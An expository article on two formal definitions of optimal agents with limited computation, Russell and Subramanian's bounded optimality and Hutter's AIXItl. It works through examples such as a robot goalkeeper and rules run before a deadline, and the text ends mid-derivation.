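# Bounded optimality and AIXItl: two definitions of the best agent with limited computation

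## Agents, programs and the time a decision takes

Bounded optimality and AIXItl are two definitions, both from artificial intelligence research, of the best agent possible with limited computing power. Both address the problem that working out the best action takes time. An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program or a robot. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995) call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program its machine can run. AIXItl is a particular agent. Marcus Hutter (2000) derived it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* from AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all admitted programs below a certain length and running time and follows the one that reports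 the highest provable reward.

In tournament chess, a player who runs out of time loses, whatever the position on the board. A computer can in principle find the best move in any position by searching every relevant line of play down to a win, a loss or a draw, and working back from those outcomes. Russell and Subramanian note that such a program will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. It would run out of time while still analysing its first move. Because nothing in the program responds to the clock, it would continue searching and output the move long after it had lost the game.

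### What the agent does and what its program computes

Russell and Subramanian set up their definitions to make this kind of failure visible. Time runs in ticks numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each tick the environment is in some state, the agent receives a *percept* (the information its sensors provide about that state), and the agent performs an *action*. The state and action together determine the next state. The environment moves to its next state at every tick, even if the agent's program has not yet reached a decision and the action is empty. The designer defines success by supplying a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to the whole history of states. The agent need not contain any representation of this function. An environment and a utility function together make a *task environment*.

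An *agent function* f maps everything the agent has perceived so far to its action at that moment, and "no action yet" counts as an action. It describes behaviour from the outside. An *agent program*, written p here and l in the 1995 paper, is the code that produces the behaviour when a particular machine M runs it. M is a fixed interpreter. At each tick it takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action:

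(new internal state, action) = M(p, internal state, percept)

A program p running on a machine M implements one agent function, which maps each possible sequence of percepts to the resulting actions. Russell and Subramanian write this function as Agent(p, M). The notation includes M because the program alone does not determine what the agent does.

For example, suppose a robot goalkeeper faces a penalty. The ball leaves the spot at tick 0, goes left or right with equal probability, and crosses the line at tick 2, so a dive to the correct side at tick 0 or tick 1 saves it. A save has utility 1 and a goal has utility 0. Program p needs six instructions to work out the side from the camera image and order the dive. Machine M executes two instructions per tick, and 3M is the same machine running three times as fast. Now suppose the ball goes left.

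| Tick | Ball | Action of p on M | Action of p on 3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leaves the spot | none yet | dive left |
| 1 | in the air | none yet | none |
| 2 | over the line | dive left | none |

The same code has utility 1 on 3M and 0 on M. A cruder program that uses a single instruction to dive left without looking has an expected utility of ½ on either machine. The guessing program is therefore better than the calculating one on M but worse on 3M, so reading the two programs isn't enough to tell which one to install.

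Suppose also that no program can find the side in fewer than six instructions. M gets through only four by the end of tick 1, so no program on M dives to the correct side in time for both kinds of shot. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* on a machine if some program on that machine produces every action at its proper tick. Computability requires only that some program eventually return the right output, so the perfect goalkeeper is computable on M even though it is not feasible there.

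### Perfect and calculative rationality

*Perfect rationality* is the classical standard in economics and philosophy. A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived, with no allowance for computing time. To write this down, let **E** be the set of environments that the designer considers possible, each with a probability, and let V(f, **E**) be the expected utility of the history that agent function f brings about. The perfectly rational agent has the function

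f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**)

where argmax picks out the f with the largest V. The maximisation covers all agent functions whatever, and no machine appears in it. Perfect rationality does not require omniscience: a perfectly rational goalkeeper with a broken camera can only guess, and saves half the penalties. It does require the agent to draw every relevant consequence of its percepts without delay.

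*Calculative rationality* is a weaker standard. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began deliberating. The exhaustive chess program has this property, and so does the goalkeeper on M, which always dives to the correct side. Russell and Subramanian trace the standard's influence in artificial intelligence to John McCarthy, who put what a program could do in principle ahead of what it could do in practice. This was in the field's early years, when researchers had few formal results on how hard the problems were. They would first build a program that was right in principle, then use speedups and approximations to bring it closer to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are poor starting points for an agent that has to act in time, but they say they have not proved it.

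No real machine is perfectly rational in a non-trivial environment because, like the goalkeeper, it cannot always find the best action in time. A machine executes finitely many instructions per tick, but f_opt requires the best action at every tick, including the one at which an unexpected percept arrives. If finding that action takes more instructions than the tick allows, the action comes late and f_opt is infeasible. Such cases are common. Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* gives the example of belief networks, which are graphs of how the probability of one proposition depends on others. Calculating probabilities in complex networks is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method avoids an explosion of running time in the worst cases, and medical problems often need such networks. A designer could try to compute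 all the answers in advance and store them in a table, but for some tasks, such as chess, the table would not fit in the machine's memory.

The word "non-trivial" is needed because the goalkeeper on 3M is perfectly rational. Its problem requires only six instructions. In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman proposed restricting the complexity of the environment until perfect and calculative rationality coincide, which Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued against in 1991. This restriction would exclude most of the environments in which anybody wants an agent.

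### AIXI

Hutter started from a different problem, that of an agent that does not know what environment it is in. The full exposition is Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Agent and environment interact in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, the environment answers with a percept that consists of an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the next cycle begins. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could pick the best action by looking ahead through every possible course of events, averaging over percepts and maximising over its own actions. AIXI does this with the *universal mixture* ξ (the Greek letter xi) in place of the unknown probabilities. ξ is a weighted sum over all computable environments. Each candidate environment is a program q, of length ℓ(q) in bits,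 and the probability that ξ assigns to percepts e₁…eₖ after actions a₁…aₖ is

ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every q that answers a₁…aₖ with e₁…eₖ.

An environment whose program is 20 bits longer therefore gets about a million times less weight. AIXI learns by dropping programs from the sum when a percept contradicts them. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXI is a perfectly rational agent that starts with one specific set of beliefs.

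AIXI is incomputable because ξ is. Evaluating the sum exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it ever produces the percepts in question. Some programs run forever without doing so, and no general procedure can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. One can add up the weights of the programs that have produced the percepts so far, and this running total approaches ξ from below, but one can never tell how far it still has to go. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and converge on the right one, but with no way to tell when it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that under the usual definition, with an unlimited horizon and discounted rewards, AIXI is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions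 can have exactly equal value. The agent may then take either, but no such converging procedure can always establish that they are equal. The other reason is that the usual definition of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter do get a limit-computable version by changing the definition of value and requiring the agent only to come within some small ε of the optimum, but there is still no way to tell when its current answer is good enough to act on.

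### From Simon to Hutter

The objection that real agents cannot compute perfectly rational decisions is older than either definition. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1955 that economics should replace its all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality possible for organisms with limited information and computing capacity. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this programme in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. His own work centred on *satisficing*, which means deliberating until some option reaches a preset level of aspiration and then stopping. Russell and Subramanian grant that this work has descriptive value but object that it gave no general account of how a limited agent should be built. One can calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but the rest of the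 agent's design stays fixed.

The statistician Leonard Savage saw the same gap in decision theory. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In 1967 Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but admitted that he could not prove it.

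In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II", which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian read this as metalevel rationality, the best combination of computations and action for each single decision, though they allow that Good may have meant something broader. Game theorists found that limits on the players can also change which behaviour is best. In a prisoners' dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for unbounded players to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman considered players who each choose a finite automaton to play the whole game instead of choosing each move. He showed in 1985 that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each automaton has fewer states than an exponential function of the number of rounds.

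The phrase "bounded optimality" comes from Horvitz's 1987 paper, which uses the example of an intensive-care patient whose breathing is failing. An automated system has to estimate the probability of some condition before it commits to a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but delay makes it less valuable. Its total value therefore rises to a peak, then declines once waiting harms the patient more than the added precision helps. If the patient suddenly deteriorates, each further delay does more harm, and a rough method that improves quickly at first can be worth more than a slower method that would eventually be more precise. Horvitz calls a system bounded-optimal if it selects, from its available inference strategies, the one with the greatest total value for the problem at hand. His later web page, *Bounded optimality*, states the goal more broadly, as the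 best expected utility of a whole system over a sequence of challenges, given its hardware.

By 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald were applying the term "bounded optimality" to an agent's program, which had to be the best program its architecture could run. Russell and Subramanian formally defined that idea in 1995 and proved that particular programs for a class of simple machines satisfy the definition.

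Hutter's paper of 2000 came out of a different field, algorithmic information theory, in which Ray Solomonoff had shown in the 1960s how to predict a sequence from the lengths of the programs that could generate it. Hutter ignores computing time for most of the paper and considers it only near the end, where he introduces the time-bounded agent now known as AIXItl. He compares the idea behind it to monkeys typing at random until one produces Shakespeare, and says the hard part is identifying the right monkey.

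### The question

Definitions of the best agent differ in whether the time an agent spends thinking can lower its score. This can happen even if the utility function doesn't mention computation. The goalkeeper's utility has no term for instructions executed, but on machine M the robot misses the save because the ball keeps moving while the program runs its six instructions. In Hutter's cycles, the environment produces its next percept only after it receives an action. If the same penalty kick followed that protocol, the ball would stay still in the air until the robot dived. The robot would then save every shot on either M or 3M, so the speed of the machine would make no difference to the score.

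## Bounded optimality as the best program for a given machine

No program on machine M avoids every penalty, but some avoid more than others. The standard in bounded optimality is the best of these programs. Russell and Subramanian build up to it in six definitions. The first four describe how a program running on a machine produces a history of states, the fifth defines perfect rationality, and the sixth defines bounded optimality.

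### The six definitions

Definition 1, the agent function f, places no condition on how an action comes about. Russell and Subramanian leave this open deliberately, partly to accommodate researchers such as Rodney Brooks, who held that a system can do the right thing without planning or reasoning. How good a program is therefore depends only on its actions and their timing.

Definition 2 is the environment E. It consists of a set of states, one of which is the initial state, and two functions:

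next state = f_e(action, state)

percept = f_p(state)

The filter f_p lets the agent perceive less than the whole state. Both functions are deterministic, so chance enters only through the designer's uncertainty about which environment the agent will face. The penalty kick is two environments, one in which the ball goes left and one in which it goes right, each with probability ½. Russell and Subramanian say that the definitions extend to stochastic environments, but that this makes the exposition more complicated.

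In Definition 3, the machine M has a finite language L_M, the set of all programs it can run. If a program is still calculating when a tick ends, the internal state holds the partial result and the action is null, though some programs instead repeat their previous action until they have a new one.

Definition 4 connects the machine to the environment. The environment and the program each start in their initial state. At each tick, f_p produces a percept, M produces an action and a new internal state, and f_e produces the next state of the environment. Running this loop for every possible sequence of percepts gives the agent function Agent(p, M). Many of a slow program's actions respond to out-of-date percepts. For example, the calculating goalkeeper on M dives at tick 2 in response to the image from tick 0, although the current percept shows the ball over the line.

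The feasible agent functions form the set

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(p, M) for some p in L_M}

Since L_M is finite, Feasible(M) is finite too, whereas there are infinitely many computable functions.

To score a program, the designer applies the utility function U to the history that results from running it:

V(p, M, E) = U(the history that Agent(p, M) brings about in E)

For a set **E** of possible environments, V(p, M, **E**) is the average of these values, weighted by the designer's probabilities. Definition 5, perfect rationality, selects the best f from all agent functions. Definition 6 selects the best program that M can run:

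p_opt = argmax V(p, M, **E**), taken over every p in L_M

An agent is bounded-optimal for M and **E** if its program is p_opt. No program on M saves both penalties, so the maximum value is ½. The program that always dives left and the program that always dives right both score ½, so both are bounded-optimal, although the perfectly rational agent function has a value of 1. On 3M the calculating program also reaches 1, so it is both bounded-optimal and perfectly rational.

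### Why the maximum ranges over programs

Perfect rationality maximises over actions, whether or not any program can produce them in time. An obvious repair is to maximise over deliberations as well. This is metalevel rationality, or Good's "type II" rationality as Russell and Subramanian interpret it. They picture an agent with an object-level machine, which carries out computations that end in the choice of an action, and a metalevel machine, which chooses which computations to run. The agent is rational at the metalevel if no other pair of deliberation and action available to it would have given higher utility.

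Good applied the idea to chess. Each object-level step expands a position in the game tree. The program generates the positions that can follow, evaluates them, and passes the values back up the tree to update which move looks best. The metalevel-rational program carries out the sequence of expansions that leads to the best move, among all sequences that finish within the time limit for that move. This is usually the move a perfectly rational player would make. Russell and Subramanian call this agreement "accidental", because the program might have abandoned the move if it had more time.

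That sequence is hard to find. Suppose the program has time for ten expansions and at least 30 positions to choose from at each step. It then has at least 30^10 possible sequences, or about 590 trillion, and it can't know which of them ends in the best move without already knowing the best move. Good proposed a metalevel procedure for chess that was simple and nearly practical, but it was far from optimal. Metalevel rationality gives no reason to use such a procedure. If the standard covers one decision and ignores the time spent choosing the computation, the best computation is better than the second best, however hard it is to find.

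This standard can be far beyond what any program can achieve, as a small example shows. An agent has five ticks to answer each of a long series of problems. Method A solves only problems of kind *a*, method B solves only problems of kind *b*, and each takes four ticks. Eighty per cent of the problems are of kind *a*, and telling the kinds apart takes three ticks. A correct answer in time has utility 1, and only these two methods can produce one.

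| Program | Kind *a* (80%) | Kind *b* (20%) | Expected utility per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run A | solved | wrong | 0.8 |
| Always run B | wrong | solved | 0.2 |
| Identify the kind, then run the matching method | too late | too late | 0 |

On a problem of kind *b*, the best computation is B, which finishes within the limit. Metalevel rationality therefore requires running B on these problems and A on the rest, but no program can follow this rule in time. The bounded-optimal program always runs A. This is the wrong computation for a fifth of the problems, but no other program does better.

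### The regress, and how it ends

Trying to fix metalevel rationality by counting the cost of the metalevel too leads to an infinite regress. The agent would have to find the best way of choosing a method, given that choosing takes time, but finding that way also takes time. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) presents the regress in the notation of the economist John Conlisk. Instead of a problem P, the agent solves F(P), which is P with the cost of deliberation included. Since reasoning about F(P) also has a cost, the agent should solve F(F(P)), and so on without end. Most researchers who include deliberation costs stop at F(P) and assume this is good enough.

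The philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the same regress with a decision about retirement savings in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022). The options in the first problem are amounts of money. The next problem adds procedures for deciding on an amount, and the one after that adds ways of selecting a procedure. The effort needed to solve the problem grows rapidly with each level, and the benefit soon shrinks. Some theorists have tried to define a limit to the whole hierarchy and derive the rational choice from it. Thorstad objects that an agent responding to such a limit, which may lie beyond infinitely many levels, has little in common with the bounded agents the theory was supposed to describe.

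Choosing a program avoids the regress because a program contains all of its own deliberation. M has to execute the instructions for every metalevel in the program, and the environment keeps changing in the meantime. V(p, M, **E**) scores the resulting history, so it accounts for the delay from every level. For example, the third program in the table is a metareasoner, and its score of 0 reflects the three ticks it spends identifying the problem. The designer still has to find the program, but does this before tick 0, so the search takes no time from the agent.

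The choice of program also has to cover the agent's whole life. Russell and Subramanian point out that metalevel rationality and bounded optimality coincide for an agent built to make one decision in one situation. The designer of such an agent could write the right action into the program. If every penalty went left, a program that dives left without looking would be perfect on any machine that can execute it in time. Deliberation is worth the time only when one program has to handle many situations and the designer can neither foresee which will arise nor store an answer for each.

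Moral philosophers made a similar move from single acts to general policies when they turned from act utilitarianism to rule utilitarianism, although they were concerned with conflicts between individual and society rather than with computing time. Daniel Dennett came closer to bounded optimality in 1986, using the example of how a philosophy department admits PhD students. He looked for an equilibrium among decision procedures and concluded that the best one may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

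### Chess on an eight-megabyte PC

Russell and Subramanian illustrate Definition 6 with a personal computer that plays chess under tournament rules against human grandmasters. The computer has 8 megabytes (2^26 bits) of program memory, so it can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Each program has an expected score against the grandmasters, including losses on time. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest expected score, and any program with that score is bounded-optimal.

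The argument assumes that the computer has finite memory, but it assumes very little else about the computer and nothing about chess. It would fail with unlimited memory. For example, if the best program of length n scored 1 − 1/n, then for every program there would be a longer one that scored higher, so no program would be best. Russell and Subramanian do not say which chess program is best for this PC.

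### The optimum exists, but nobody can name it

The joke is an admission that we can prove some program among 2^(2^26) is best and still know almost nothing about what it is like. Das argues that for any reasonably complex problem, a bounded-optimal agent will be extremely hard to design, and proving that a given program is optimal may also be hard.

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π illustrates this. Suppose that in every environment in the designer's set, the agent must give the same digit but has too little time to compute it. A program that prints the correct digit without any calculation is bounded-optimal. There are ten candidates, one for each possible digit, but the designer cannot tell which is best without knowing the digit. So although Definition 6 permits an agent that doesn't know all the consequences of what it knows, identifying p_opt can still require the designer to know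 them.

Russell and Subramanian accept much of this. They call strict bounded optimality a "philosophical landmark" that may be too strong to allow many interesting general results, so they propose a weaker, asymptotic version. Their main reply is to start small, which Russell describes in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) as taking a very restricted type of machine and a restricted kind of environment, and solving the problem there. The 1995 paper does this for a class of simple programs that must act before a deadline, with a mail-sorting machine as its example.

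Another reply is that one can use V without knowing where its maximum lies. To compare two chess programs on the same PC, a designer can play both against a sample of opponents under tournament conditions and keep the one with the better results. Das defends bounded optimality as a goal in a similar way, arguing that if one algorithm does better than another with the same computing resources and the same assumptions about the problems to come, it is the one to use. This is a good reason to evaluate programs by V, but it doesn't show that anybody can get close to p_opt, since the better of two programs may still be bad. Bounded optimality still has an advantage over perfect rationality, because at least one program on the machine meets the standard.

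### It depends on the machine and on the designer's beliefs

The best program for one machine or distribution of environments may be poor for another. On the personal web page *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz accepts that there is more than one kind of bounded optimality, since each set of constraints on a system's construction defines its own class.

Dependence on the machine does little to weaken the definition. The guessing goalkeeper does better than the calculating one on M and worse on 3M, so any ranking that ignored the machine would be wrong for one of the two machines. Russell and Subramanian describe their standard as machine-dependent for this reason.

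The dependence on the distribution is more serious. Suppose the designer believes that 70% of penalties go left, and installs the program that always dives left. Under those beliefs, its expected value is 0.7. If 70% in fact go right, it saves only 30%, while the opposite program would have saved 70%. Das asks what should happen when the beliefs built into an agent are completely wrong, and finds no obvious criterion for which problems a designer should expect. He imagines an agent, Mary, who must make 100 predictions, each either 0 or 1, and learns the right answer after each. Full Bayesian updating, which means recalculating all her probabilities after each answer, would take too much computation. Several standard learning algorithms would be feasible, but none clearly does best across all domains. Das concludes that the question of how Mary should predict has no definite answer, even when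 her resources are exactly specified. Under Definition 6, it has a definite answer once somebody specifies the distribution of problems, though that answer may be impossible to work out.

Perfect rationality has the same weakness, because Definition 5 also maximises an average over **E**. A designer who is unsure about the environment can include a wider range of possibilities in **E**, and the best program may then be one that learns from its percepts. This helps only if the program has enough room to learn. Russell and Subramanian expect that without enough room there may be no stable best configuration, and the agent will have to adapt over a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

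Das's own answer is to test algorithms on the most realistic problems possible and prefer the one we would let control our own behaviour in that domain. He also points out that an agent that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets on one limited machine may be bounded-optimal for all these tasks together but not for any one of them alone. Someone who only watched it buy tickets could easily find a better program for that job and wrongly conclude that the agent was badly designed.

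### It gives the agent no procedure

Definition 6 is meant for whoever chooses the program, and an agent in the middle of a difficult decision cannot use it to work out what to do next. Das writes that bounded optimality has shifted the burden of rationality to the designer, "but the burden still exists". He still thinks it more sensible to require one large optimisation from the designer than one from the agent at every decision.

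A standard of correctness need not also be a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative theories, which are standards for judging decisions, from prescriptive theories, which are recommendations for making them. In its example, Peano's axioms define correct addition, but nobody would teach children to add by giving them the axioms. In the same way, Definition 6 is a standard for judging programs, and the agent's procedure is whatever its program contains. For the goalkeeper on M, that procedure is to dive left.

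This leaves open how to judge the dive itself. Suppose the camera image already shows the ball going right, but M cannot extract that information in time, and the bounded-optimal program dives left. A tradition going back to Simon calls an action rational if it results from an appropriate way of deciding. Thorstad objects that this requires the same verdict on a procedure and on everything it produces. A person can have good reasons for relying on quick intuition in general and still form an irrational belief when the intuition goes wrong. He would judge actions, ways of deliberating and ways of choosing how to deliberate separately, each by whether it is the best available at its own level. By this standard, the goalkeeper's dive is bad even though it is running the right program.

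Russell disagrees. He holds that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it amounts to asking what one should do when one cannot calculate what one should do, and that one can ask only which configuration would do best on average. Definition 6 doesn't settle this disagreement. It ranks programs, not single actions, so a reader can accept it and still agree with Thorstad that the dive was a mistake. Russell's further claim needs more support than the impossibility of computing the best action in time, because Definition 5 assigns the goalkeeper a best action whether or not M can find it.

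### What Russell kept and changed

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian claimed that artificial intelligence can usefully be characterised as the study of bounded optimality, though they allowed that the claim might not stand the test of time. Russell's 1997 article *Rationality and Intelligence*, which Das quotes, describes bounded optimality as stepping "outside the agent" and requiring the program to be rational rather than each of its decisions. The article also repeats the case against metalevel rationality, which is that perfect rationality is as unattainable at the metalevel as it is for actions, and that calculative rationality is useless there. When Russell updated the article in 2016, he still proposed bounded optimality as a definition of intelligence.

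The 2017 account keeps the argument that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, so one program, or a small class of equivalent ones, does better than the rest. It also denies that bounded systems have rational actions. This goes further than the 1995 paper, which objected that no program could satisfy perfect rationality. Russell also reports that many people now reinterpret apparent human irrationality as bounded optimality. With enough assumptions, one can show that a program well suited to the limits of human hardware would make the same mistakes people do.

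Russell also became more favorable toward metareasoning. The 1995 paper describes techniques for controlling an agent's deliberation as useful approximations, but states that there is no reason to suppose they are optimal in any sense. In 2017 Russell describes a general method called rational metareasoning, in which the agent does the computations it expects to improve its final decision most quickly. He reports very good results with it in game-playing programs, and suggests that intelligence may consist of a single algorithm that estimates the value of each possible computation and performs the most valuable one. Such a program may or may not be p_opt for a given machine, because its estimates also take time. If the machine has five ticks and testing for the kind of problem takes three, a program that runs the test before choosing its method has too little time left to solve the problem.

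## Environments with deadlines where the best program can be constructed

The eight-megabyte PC has a best chess program, but nobody knows which program it is. Russell and Subramanian restrict both the environment and the machine so that they can construct the best program and prove that it is the best. They compare their method to optimal control theory, which engineers use to design controllers for physical systems. Control theorists treat the controller as practically instantaneous, whereas Russell and Subramanian study what happens when it takes time to compute.

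### Three kinds of time pressure

A task environment is *episodic* if its history divides into episodes, each of which ends when the agent takes one of a designated set of actions. The environment then resets to a random state, always with the same probabilities, and the utility of the whole history is the sum of the episodes' utilities. For a letter-sorting machine, for example, an episode begins when a letter arrives and ends when the machine sends it to a bin. The designer can treat each letter as a separate decision, because a program that does better on the average letter also does better in total. This assumes that every program handles the same number of letters, which is reasonable if the machine doesn't control when letters arrive.

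A task environment is *real-time* if the utility of an action depends on when the agent takes it. Russell and Subramanian define three such regimes.

Under a *fixed deadline*, an action that ends the episode has the same utility at any time up to a known moment, and has no effect on utility after it. The penalty kick has a fixed deadline at tick 1. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a constraint on the utility function rather than as a feature of the environment. They point out that a starter's pistol also marks a known moment, and differs from a deadline only in that acting early, rather than late, spoils the result.

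Under a *fixed time cost*, utility falls by a constant amount c for each unit of delay, so the same action is worth c(t₂ − t₁) less at time t₂ than at time t₁. Keeping a taxi waiting is an example. Utility has a finite range, so no environment can be like this forever, but the definition is a useful approximation when delays are short and c is small.

A *stochastic deadline* falls at a random time, and the designer knows only its probability distribution. Russell and Subramanian assume that the agent receives a signal, the *herald*, when the deadline comes, and that it still meets the deadline if it responds immediately. The term comes from Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), where a herald is an observation that lets a robot predict a later event. Russell and Subramanian leave out the case without a herald, where the agent has to choose when to stop without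 knowing whether it still has time, like an author who keeps improving a paper while a rival may publish first. Frazier and Yu's *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* studies a related problem from neuroscience, in which a decision-maker gathers evidence about competing hypotheses and has to commit to one before a random deadline.

As in the goalkeeper example, none of these regimes penalizes computation itself. Even c penalizes only elapsed time, since the taxi fare rises whether or not the passenger is thinking.

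### A machine that runs rules in order

The designer starts with a set of n decision procedures, or *rules*. Each rule takes the percept from the start of the episode and recommends an action after a fixed run time t. Its quality q is the expected utility of carrying out that action at the start of the episode. The analysis uses only t and q, so a rule could be a neural network, a search procedure or a blind guess.

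A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them one after another, each on the same initial percept, until the sequence ends or the deadline arrives. It then takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that finished. An interrupted rule contributes nothing, and the value is 0 if no rule has finished. Dean and Boddy introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can be stopped at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. A sequence of increasingly good rules has this property even though the individual rules don't, and its answers improve each time a rule finishes.

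A program in this language can't pass partial results from one rule to the next, choose its second rule based on the first rule's result, or select a recommendation because it seems more certain in this particular case. The theorems identify the best sequence of the given rules, but a program in a richer language might do better on the same processor.

For a fixed deadline, Theorem 1 states that a single rule is bounded-optimal, namely the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. Take the three rules that Russell and Subramanian use as an example:

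| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.2 | 2 s |
| r₂ | 0.5 | 5 s |
| r₃ | 0.7 | 7 s |

If the deadline is at 6 seconds, the best program is r₂ alone, which is worth 0.5. Running r₁ first would delay r₂ until 7 seconds, leaving the machine to act on r₁'s recommendation, which is worth only 0.2. The theorem also gives the right answer for the goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper's rules are to guess (quality ½) and to work out the side (quality 1), only guessing finishes in time on M, but both do on 3M.

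For a fixed time cost, the best program is the single rule with the highest q − ct (Theorem 2). At a cost of 0.05 per second, r₃ is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, r₂ is worth 0.25 and r₁ is worth 0.10. Running all three would take 14 seconds and be worth 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. Both theorems are easy to prove because the machine acts on only one recommendation, so any other rule in the sequence takes time and adds nothing to the final action.

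### Why an uncertain deadline can favour a sequence

A designer who doesn't know the deadline can't pick the one rule that fits it. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be at 3 seconds or 10 seconds. The best program would be r₁ if the designer knew it was 3, and r₃ if the designer knew it was 10. On its own, r₁ is worth 0.2 and r₃ is worth ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. The sequence r₁r₃ finishes r₁ at 2 seconds, before the early deadline, and r₃ at 9 seconds, before the late one, so it is worth ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.45. Running r₁ first delays r₃ by two seconds but ensures that one rule has finished if the deadline is early.

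The general formula follows from the fixed-deadline case. Let T_i be the time at which the i-th rule of a program p finishes, and Q_i the highest quality among its first i rules. If the deadline falls between T_i and T_(i+1), the machine acts on the best of the first i rules, so the episode has expected utility Q_i. Let P_d(t) be the probability that the deadline has come by time t. Multiplying each Q_i by the probability that the deadline falls in the corresponding interval, and adding up, gives what Russell and Subramanian number as Equation 5:

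V(p) = Σ [P_d(T_(i+1)) − P_d(T_i)] Q_i, summed over the rules i = 1, …, m in the program

For the last rule, P_d(T_(m+1)) counts as 1, because no further rule replaces its recommendation.

In the paper's own example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds. The program r₁r₂r₃ finishes r₁ at 2 seconds and r₂ at 7, and would finish r₃ at 14, when the deadline has certainly passed. Its value is therefore

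(0.7 − 0.2) × 0.2 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 0.7 = 0.10 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.25

The *performance profile* of a program gives, for each time t, the quality of the action the machine would take if interrupted at t. For r₁r₂r₃, the profile is 0 until 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds, 0.5 until 14 seconds, and 0.7 after that. If the deadline is uniform, the value of a program is the area under its profile up to the last possible deadline, divided by the length of that period. Here the area up to 10 seconds is 5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and dividing by 10 gives 0.25 again.

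The same calculation for every sequence in increasing order of quality gives a less encouraging picture of sequences:

| Program | Rules finish at (s) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | 0.16 |
| r₂ | 5 | 0.25 |
| r₃ | 7 | 0.21 |
| r₁r₂ | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₃ | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| r₂r₃ | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| r₁r₂r₃ | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

The second rule alone, r₂, does as well as any sequence. When Russell and Subramanian later compare r₁r₂ with a universal program on a faster machine, they call r₁r₂ a bounded-optimal program for this deadline. That is correct, but r₂ is simpler.

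The ties have a simple explanation. Suppose the deadline is uniform and the designer puts a new rule a in front of a program p, with the longer program still finishing before the last possible deadline. Then

V(ap) = V(p) + q_a P_d(t₁) − q_m P_d(t_a)

where t₁ is the run time of the first rule in p and q_m is the quality of the last, with the rules in increasing order of quality. The second term is the gain from having a's recommendation available while the next rule runs. The third is the loss from starting everything else later. Putting r₁ in front of r₂ gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The two cancel because every rule in the example has a quality of exactly one tenth of its run time in seconds.

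Under a uniform deadline, it is therefore worth running a shorter rule before a longer one if the shorter rule has more quality per second. If r₁ had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the gain would be 0.15 and the loss still 0.10, so r₁r₂ would be worth 0.30 and would beat every single rule. So an uncertain deadline makes a sequence strictly better only if some rule gives a quick answer that is good enough to justify delaying the longer rule.

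### Finding the best sequence

The designer can ignore most possible sequences. If a rule comes after one of higher quality, removing it never does harm, because the machine would not have acted on it and every later rule now finishes sooner. So some optimal sequence is in increasing order of quality. For a similar reason, a slow rule never needs to come before one that is both faster and better. Adding a better rule z at the end of an ordered sequence can't do harm either. It changes the value by

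(q_z − q_m) × [1 − P_d(T_m + t_z)]

which is the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline leaves time for it. This is never negative, so some optimal sequence ends with the best rule of all, although that rule may have no chance of finishing, like r₃ at the end of r₁r₂r₃.

Ordering the rules still leaves 2ⁿ candidates, or about a trillion for 40 rules. Russell and Subramanian avoid checking them one by one by using *dynamic programming*, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. Number the rules in increasing order of quality, and let S(i, t) be the highest value of any sequence that ends with rule i at time t. Then

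S(i, t) = max over k < i of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k)(1 − P_d(t))]

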